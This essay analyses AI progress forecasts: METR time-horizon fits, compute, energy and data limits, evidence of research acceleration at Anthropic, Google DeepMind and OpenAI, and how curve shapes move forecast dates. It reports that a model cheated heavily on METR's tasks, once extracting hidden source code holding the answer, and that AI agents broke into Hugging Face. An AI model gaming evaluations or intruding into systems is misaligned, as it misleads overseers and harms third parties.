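In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani reanalysed METR's time-horizon results for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. They argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Their simplest fit was a single logistic curve with its inflection point, where the time horizon in hours grows fastest, on 6 June 2025.

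Their second model multiplies base ability by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They place the inflection point for base ability in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning in June 2026. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new technology can sustain total growth while an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. In their model, exponential growth can continue only if new breakthroughs keep coming.

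The table gives the typical error of each fit, taken as the square root of the mean squared error.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and the curves had different numbers of parameters and different fitting targets. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising errors in minutes. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold would add only about three minutes of error, so the last few models largely determine the curve's shape.

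Later results contradict the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, would put the ceiling at about four. METR's newer task suite gave higher estimates for models of that period, which would raise the ceiling to perhaps six hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists three models from late 2025 and early 2026 near that level, with GPT-5.2 at 5.9 hours, GPT-5.4 at 5.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the early Claude Mythos Preview reached 17, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours that is entirely above that ceiling.

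The model with two components is harder to test because it departs from METR's trend only after July 2026. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. The lowest figure would fit a plateau and the highest would be far above the trend, but METR doesn't consider any of them reliable. The ECI measures something different, but its steady rise through November 2026 is better evidence against a plateau.

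The failed fit weakens the paper's main argument less. Ge and colleagues aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they repeat that aim in *Position*, a later version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every period. One has a ceiling of 100, another a ceiling of 1,000, and the third has no ceiling.

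| Periods | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four periods, the values differ by only about 13%, even though the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. An S-curve that has reached half its ceiling is about a factor of 2 below the exponential it first resembled, and METR's usual error for a single model is also about a factor of 2. Horizons could therefore get halfway to a ceiling before one model's result clearly showed the slowdown. Results from several models together would show it sooner.

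One reason METR gives for not using logistic fits is that tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when all the data come from the left side of the curve. For the same reason, the fits can't rule out a ceiling. Scott Alexander's advice to name the cause of a predicted ceiling is therefore more useful than another curve fit.

### Electricity, chips and money

A limit can cap progress at some level, lower its growth rate or only delay it. Suppose a quantity grows 4x a year. After a one-year delay, it stays at a quarter of the value it would otherwise have had. If growth instead slows to 2x a year, the quantity is at a quarter of that value after two years and a sixty-fourth after six.

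Limits on electricity supply mostly cause delays. 秦 (2026) reports in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* that OpenAI has arranged to buy 3.2 gigawatts for a data centre in Georgia, which the utility will deliver in stages between 2028 and 2032. That is well above the 1.9 gigawatts that all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. If bigger projects keep taking longer to connect, the growth rate will fall. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean 2.5x annual growth, down from about 3x.

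Chip shortages have also been temporary so far. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, not the processors themselves. Supply can grow quickly when a bottleneck eases. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Total chip production is a more lasting limit on growth. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which is feasible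 only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Investors are still supplying the money. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* estimates AI-related investment worldwide at $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an August analysis concluding that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. If annual spending stopped rising, compute would still grow, but more slowly. For example, if the world's AI compute had just tripled in a year, spending then stayed flat, each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year and no chips wore out, compute would grow by 87%, 60% and 49% over the next three years. Growth would eventually settle at 30% a year.

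### Data and the end of fast reinforcement-learning growth

A shortage of data would make extra compute less useful. Llama 3.1 is a small example. Its developers trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions on the same text, which may be why horizons levelled off for the largest models in the slowdown paper's test. A general shortage would lower the growth rate. Performance on skills with hardly any usable data could stop improving until developers found another way to train them.

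The AI Futures Model doesn't include data separately, but assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would make his forecasts a little later, mainly if synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, can't fully replace human data.

If rapid growth in reinforcement learning ended, the growth rate would fall, but past gains would remain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that returns might diminish when developers keep adding reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model. It also cited signs that gains from pretraining were shrinking, and it expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. METR's estimate is 129 days, and its whole interval of 104 to 158 days is below that, so the expected slowdown hadn't appeared in the horizons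 METR had measured by spring 2026.

### Steps that have to happen in order

Some work takes time however many AI researchers a company has. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, with eight months of research that AI can speed up and four months of training and testing that it can't. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle takes 4.8 months. Even if the research were instant, the cycle would take four months. Steps that AI can't speed up set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so they cap the growth rate unless each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last.

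Retraining a model to apply a better method is one of these steps. The AI Futures Project's model left it out until August 2026, when the group began simulating the leading company's training run. With this change, the model forecasts somewhat slower progress after the Automated Coder and a lower chance of extremely fast progress.

Brendan Halstead suspects that the model still leaves out other sequential steps, because real AI research has many more interacting stages. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore requires at least six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He expects this to matter mainly in the fastest scenarios. It delays the later milestone by at most six months and doesn't change when the Automated Coder arrives.

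### Could AI research labour make up for slower compute growth?

The version of the slowdown paper's model that includes labour can be used to estimate how much AI would have to contribute to keep the trend steady. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year, instead of 1.6x, for horizons to keep growing at the old rate. If hiring continued at its old pace, AI would have to multiply each employee's contribution by another 4.2 every year, or more than 70-fold over three years.

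For comparison, Thomas Kwa's central estimate is that AI had raised total output per researcher at Anthropic about 2.5-fold by mid-2026. If AI doubled each employee's contribution every year, it would offset roughly half the loss from slower compute growth. This calculation is also generous to AI, since it assumes extra labour can substitute for scarce compute without limit.

Influences that speed up and slow down growth would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but METR's measurement errors are large enough that a rough balance could look like steady growth for a year or two. Recent progress may already reflect a similar balance, if pretraining improved just as the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were fading. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that its causes are steady.

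### Deliberate limits on the pace

Governments or companies could also choose to slow AI development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that they don't, and have described what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none.

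Anyone who expects deliberate limits therefore has to move the forecast dates later. Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If there is also an independent 25% chance that deliberate limits prevent it until after 2035, these probabilities fall to 45% and 60%, and the median moves from before 2030 to around the end of 2031.

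The effect also depends on the kind of limit. A pause in all AI development delays every later milestone by about the length of the pause, or by less if research continues during it. A ceiling on ability, such as one based on the perplexity measure that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, keeps ability from rising past a set level until someone raises that level.

The effect of compute limits is the hardest to assess, because forecasters disagree about how much software progress depends on compute. If governments froze the amount of compute available for AI research, software would improve more and more slowly in the slowdown paper's model. If AI could do all the research and Forethought's return r were above 1, software progress would keep accelerating on the same chips.

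A limit on releasing models would make public benchmark results a misleading measure of AI progress. According to Metavert, METR estimated in its risk report for February and March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. If companies could develop stronger models but not release them, this gap would widen, and public results could level off while progress inside the companies continued.

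## Has the speed-up already begun?

During 2026, most of the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came from Anthropic. In the spring, one of its models scored well above the company's trend. By November, METR had concluded from unpublished data that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported much smaller changes or none.

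### One model above the line

Anthropic's best AECI scores rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 1 point above the trend, which is within the usual error. But a company's rate of progress depends on its best model at each date, and Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show that progress returned to the old pace.

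A single high score can't establish a new growth rate, because the rate it implies depends on when the faster growth began. In each row of the table, Anthropic's scores are assumed to have stayed on the old trend line until the date in the first column.

| Faster growth began | Months until Mythos Preview | Points gained | Growth relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 12.6 | 1.9x |
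| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.5 | 10.9 | 2.1x |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 | 8.1 | 3.6x |

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for the jump. It might be chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind its rivals on ECI. The company might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Its models might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would make further gains easier. Or AI might have made its researchers so productive that the feedback loop had started. Todd couldn't rule any of these out, but thought chance, catching up and extra compute were the most plausible.

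Extra compute could easily account for the whole jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion in which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. At that rate, the 5.8-point jump requires only 2.4 times as much effective compute as the trend would have given. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that such a jump may be temporary. Later models would improve more slowly once compute returned to its trend, though perhaps still faster than before the jump.

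Todd doubted that AI assistance was the cause. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated that AI raised researchers' productivity by about 1.6x. Todd calculated that this would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2x, because research also needs compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and likewise attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The company acknowledged that this was the evidence it was least able to make public.

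Forecasters also disagreed about what to compare the model with. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, but that the field as a whole had not accelerated. Mowshowitz thought it more useful to compare the new model with earlier Claude models. He argued that if the earlier models had all underperformed on the index for the same reasons and the newest one no longer did, forecasters should expect its successors to do better too.

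Todd listed some results to watch for over the next three months, including Mythos Preview's time horizon. From its AECI score, he expected about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR measured about 16 hours and 4 hours, respectively. The task suite was unreliable for tasks that long, so the lower figures were weak evidence against a large jump in coding ability. More useful evidence came from the models Anthropic built next, most of which it hadn't released.

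### Eleven weeks with internal data

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, the company plans to strengthen security and monitor its AI development much more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had already criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it.

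Anthropic invited METR to investigate, and METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. They published their findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what they could examine:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency
- headcount and spending on AI agents
- surveys and internal documents about research that AI did on its own
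- about 15 interviews with key staff

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Overall, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. METR's main published evidence was the AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

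The 1.9x is METR's ratio of how fast AECI has risen since October 2025 to how fast it rose up to then. If the earlier rate was close to the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic had calculated, the later rate was about 26, or about 12 points a year more than the earlier trend.

### Why the unreleased models mattered

Besides scores for Anthropic's released models, METR had scores for three stronger models that the company had kept internal. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models' scores are hard to reconcile with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, though one could still argue for that pattern from the released models alone. The Indian Express reports that the internal models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

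Including these three models also raised the estimate. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7x, and Infobae reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The last scores in a short series strongly affect its slope, and the three models supply the latest scores in a period that covers only the year since October 2025.

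Private data also put Anthropic closer to its threshold. Rodriguez reports in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR got a speed-up of 1.97x when it used the private figures behind the August report. METR concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration. Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

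### What a doubled rate requires

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but that had also been true before October 2025. If compute kept growing at the same rate, software efficiency must have started improving more than twice as fast for the total rate of progress to double.

The size of that change depends on how fast software was improving beforehand. Suppose AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute keeps growing 5x a year. In continuous rates, let c be the growth of compute and s the old growth of software. Raising the total by a factor of 1.9 then requires software to grow at

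1.9 × (c + s) − c

The table shows this calculation for two estimates of earlier software growth. The last column uses METR's estimate that AI supplies 80% of the extra growth in AECI.

| Software growth before | Software growth needed now | Increase in software's growth rate | Increase that AI must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 34x a year | 3.2x | 2.8x |
| 10x a year | about 340x a year | 2.5x | 2.2x |

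These increases are large compared with most people's summer forecasts. In the earlier CES example, where infinitely fast coding raises experiment throughput 20x, coding would have to be about 12 times as fast to raise throughput 2.2x and about 27 times as fast to raise it 2.8x. In August, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2x.

Coding may have become much faster than he thought, and in informal polls Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive. Experiment compute may also be less of a limit than the example assumes, or AI may already be helping researchers choose better experiments. AECI may also have risen faster than the efficiency of Anthropic's software. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR explains that because of diminishing returns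 and the reliance on compute, other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably for that to happen.

### How much of it did AI cause?

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October. Growth was at 1.9 times its old rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred the same figure for their own forecast.

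Part of the evidence is that AECI began rising faster in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish in early 2026, but about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could try ten ideas with Claude at once.

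Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of these could explain why it lasted. METR still believed that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. This helps reconcile METR's 80% with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which the company attributed the advance to people. That model's 5.8-point lead equals nearly half of the extra 12 points Anthropic gained over the year. But the 80% describes the pace in October 2026, after AI's contribution had grown, so it doesn't apply to the whole year's gains.

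Staff told METR that AI still mainly helped people do research faster and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

### What outsiders could and couldn't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

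Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

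The philosopher Toby Ord criticizes the public part of the evidence. He argues that Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. Subtracting Mythos Preview's 5.8 points from a yearly gain of 26 leaves about 20, which is 1.5 times the old rate.

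METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can increase its compute at a steady average rate while putting an unusually large share of it into one model. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. The scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted, so outsiders can't check the other evidence, which METR says made it take the doubling more seriously.

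METR repeated the AECI analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure of about two. A single benchmark or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but these checks can't correct for a problem that affects all the scores.

One such problem is the baseline, because METR thought Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 16 points a year instead of 13.6, its current 26 points would be a speed-up of only 1.6x. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR suggested that the company might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals'.

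Catching up can raise one company's growth rate without any change at the frontier. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year, and a company that had been improving at the same rate closes a 6-point gap within a year. It gains 20 points, so its pace appears to have risen by more than 40%. It can't repeat that gain once it has reached the frontier.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a related argument by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

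AECI also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, and METR didn't know whether messier research had sped up as much, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement. It may also miss some improvement. METR noted that growth in mathematics scores hadn't sped up much, even though AI had begun to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project estimated a speed-up of about 2x. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine evidence that often had several plausible interpretations. Outside METR, the report changed some people's minds. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

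| Source | Anthropic's pace relative to its past |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | less than 2x |
| Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR, from AECI | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x to 3x) |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | about 1.4x |

The estimates in the table share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All are compatible with some acceleration, but AI would have to contribute much less to produce a 1.4x speed-up than a 2x one.

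### Google sees no acceleration in its own index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

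Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He used the term for AI that helps people build its successors, which is a much lower bar than AI that develops them alone.

Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster, if its help offsets slower gains elsewhere or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, if people's contribution to yearly progress fell from 14 points to 9 and AI added 5, AI would account for over a third of the gains, but the index would still rise 14 points. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, but his remark didn't include a growth rate that could show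 it.

The 88% figure is also hard to translate into a speed, because a person counts as contributing whether they spend two minutes approving a change or a day rewriting it. The high share of human involvement shows that Google hadn't fully automated coding, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up, since people at Anthropic also remained in charge of the work that METR found had sped up.

### Many more agents at OpenAI, slightly faster progress

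In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By then its research staff were logging 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had still been doing less work than people.

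Use grew even faster in the autumn. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that daily agent work per researcher rose from half a workday to 5.7 workdays, which Infobae describes as an 11-fold increase since May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October.

The increase in results was much smaller. OpenAI's version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while the frontier on Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but even this difference may not be real, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and cover different models.

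Research done with the newest agents may not have affected finished models yet, because developing and training a model takes months. After AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring, and researchers moved to safety work. OpenAI's index therefore partly reflects the company's choices about what to work on.

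OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August. That is a closer measure of research output than spending on agents, but available compute and the use of AI both increased at the same time, so we can't tell from this figure how much each contributed.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its members is as productive as a full team without agents, then having agents is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many staff. By the same reasoning, the answer about compute implies that having agents is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. Both figures are far below the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though Anthropic's question was about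 individuals and its models were different.

People also still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all the central ideas they named and that AI helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. This suggests that at OpenAI, AI was mostly speeding up experiments and had only begun to affect which ideas researchers tried.

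The three companies' reports support speed-ups of roughly 1.9x and 1.2x at two of them and none at the third, but each company used a different index and compared itself with its own past. If the differences are real, an acceleration at Anthropic is not yet an industry-wide one. Epoch AI's frontier line, which includes all three companies, was still rising at about 14 points a year in November, though it covers only models that outsiders can test.

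### A trend break, a temporary boost or continuing acceleration

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, a doubled rate could continue in several ways. One possibility is a trend break, in which Anthropic's progress stays at about twice its old pace. The widespread use of coding agents since October 2025 might have caused one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a precedent from 2024, when reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

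Mythos Preview's larger training run, Anthropic's catching up and the first wave of agent use could each raise growth for a year without keeping it high. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the gains from reinforcement learning would slow in this way. In the Jones equation, the boost from a one-off increase in research effort also fades as the easier discoveries run out.

The acceleration could continue if better models speed up research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR considers this a significant risk because it saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

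The next table gives the predictions for Anthropic's AECI under each possibility, starting from a rate of 26 points a year. In the temporary boost case, half of the extra growth disappears every six months. In the continuing acceleration case, the rate doubles again over the year.

| | Temporary boost | Trend break | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after 3 months | 6 points | 6 points | 7 points |
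| Gain after 6 months | 11 points | 13 points | 15 points |
| Gain after 12 months | 20 points | 26 points | 37 points |
| Yearly rate after 12 months | 17 points | 26 points | 52 points |
| Pace relative to before October 2025 | 1.2x | 1.9x | 3.8x |

The speeds of fading and acceleration are illustrative, and a slower acceleration would be harder to distinguish from a trend break. The companies' relative positions should also change. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its growth should drop to the frontier's 14 points a year now that it is near the front. If it keeps gaining 26 points a year and releases its best models, Epoch AI's public frontier should rise more steeply.

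Even weak feedback can raise the growth rate, though only to a new constant level, so AI's large share in the acceleration doesn't by itself favour the last column. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for lasting acceleration is a 15% gain in research productivity from each ECI point if software had been growing 3x a year, and about 7% if it had been growing 10x.

METR's result implies that AI raised research effort by 2.8x in the first case and 2.2x in the second, while AECI rose about 26 points. That is 4% and 3% per AECI point, well short of the thresholds. If all of AI's contribution came during the second half of the year, the figures would be about 8% and 6%, and the second would be close to its threshold of 7%.

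These averages slightly favour a trend break or a temporary boost over continuing acceleration, but they would not show a contribution that grows as models improve. METR lists three reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration: some growth rates had recently increased further, Anthropic might automate more of its research, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact. The predictions for the next three months differ by about a point, which is less than the error in a single ECI score, but by October 2027 the highest and lowest are 17 points apart.

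## How much do forecast dates depend on the shape of the curve?

Forecasters can measure how much the curve's shape matters by changing only the shape in a model. In published tests of this kind, the forecast date for automated coding moved by anything from under two years to more than twenty. The shape matters most when the milestone is many doublings away.

### Changing the curve and nothing else

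With every other input at its median, the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizon grew superexponentially and in September 2028, 20 months later, if it grew exponentially. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model's replacement gave December 2031 while still assuming superexponential growth, so the other changes to the model moved the date more than the choice of curve did.

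Kokotajlo ran a similar test on the new model in December 2025. His inputs gave 2029 for the Automated Coder with superexponential growth and 2034 with purely exponential growth. When he kept the exponential but shortened the doubling time to about four months, roughly the pace since 2024, the date moved to 2030, one year later than the superexponential forecast.

These dates come from a short calculation. The best 80% time horizons were then about half an hour. Kokotajlo's median requirement for the Automated Coder was three years of human work, or about 6,000 hours, which is 13.6 doublings away. His median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months. The table assumes that effective compute grows steadily and sets the shape parameter d to 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% less effective compute than the one before.

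| Current doubling time | Exponential | Superexponential (d = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | March 2032 | November 2029 |
| 4 months | July 2030 | October 2028 |

Two of these dates match Kokotajlo's results. The slower exponential reaches the milestone in 2032 here but in 2034 in his model, probably because his model also includes a slowdown in the growth of compute and staff, which has more time to take effect when the milestone is later.

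Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other inputs fixed, since the choice of curve also affects which horizon a forecaster should require. The required horizon matters much more on an exponential curve. With a four-month doubling time, raising the requirement from three years to Lifland's 125 years adds 22 months on the exponential curve, but only about 6 months on a superexponential curve with d = 0.92, because the last doublings take much less time.

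Thomas Kwa's research note for METR gives the widest range. He found that changing d alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to narrow that range. His own model leaves out time horizon and has 8 parameters instead of 33. In the median case, its date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. That date is most sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how slowly greater ability turns into automation. Even if β is 0.9, near the top of his range, the date is 2034, and it passes 2036 only if automation is also slow.

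Removing the shape parameter shrinks the range of forecast dates from two decades to a few years. The narrowing is partly due to Kwa's choices, since his parameter ranges are educated guesses and his model leaves out most causes of superexponential growth.

### Why the curve matters less for near milestones

The next table shows how the effect of the curve's shape depends on how far the metric still has to grow. The current doubling time is four months in every row.

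| Doublings left | Exponential | Superexponential (d = 0.92) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| 8 | 32 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| 14 | 56 months | 34 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 72 months | 39 months | 33 months |

If a milestone is four doublings away, assuming a doubling time of four months when it is actually five makes the forecast four months too early, which is twice the error from choosing the wrong curve. For a milestone 18 doublings away, the choice of curve matters more.

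Errors in assumed growth rates have also shifted long-range forecasts substantially. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Two more ways to date the Automated Coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue because forecasts based on time horizon depend heavily on the shape of the curve and the required horizon. It calls all three methods "anchors" because each one sets the effective compute required for the Automated Coder.

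The time horizon anchor works by extending the horizon until it reaches the required length. For revenue, the AI Futures Project fits an exponential relationship between ECI and the leading developer's annualised revenue, then guesses what revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrives. Because the formula depends on ECI and not directly on the date, the forecast changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. The formula leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers.

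With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters today's uplift and the current doubling time of uplift minus 1. These determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks in the model, and therefore when AI can do all of them. The forecaster doesn't have to guess the requirement separately.

Each forecaster runs the model with all three anchors and combines the results using their own weights. Uplift gets the most weight, about half in Kokotajlo's case, because the group is more confident about uplift's target and curve. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it measures coding ability more directly than revenue does.

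### Do three similar answers count as three?

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The group called it a "somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust.

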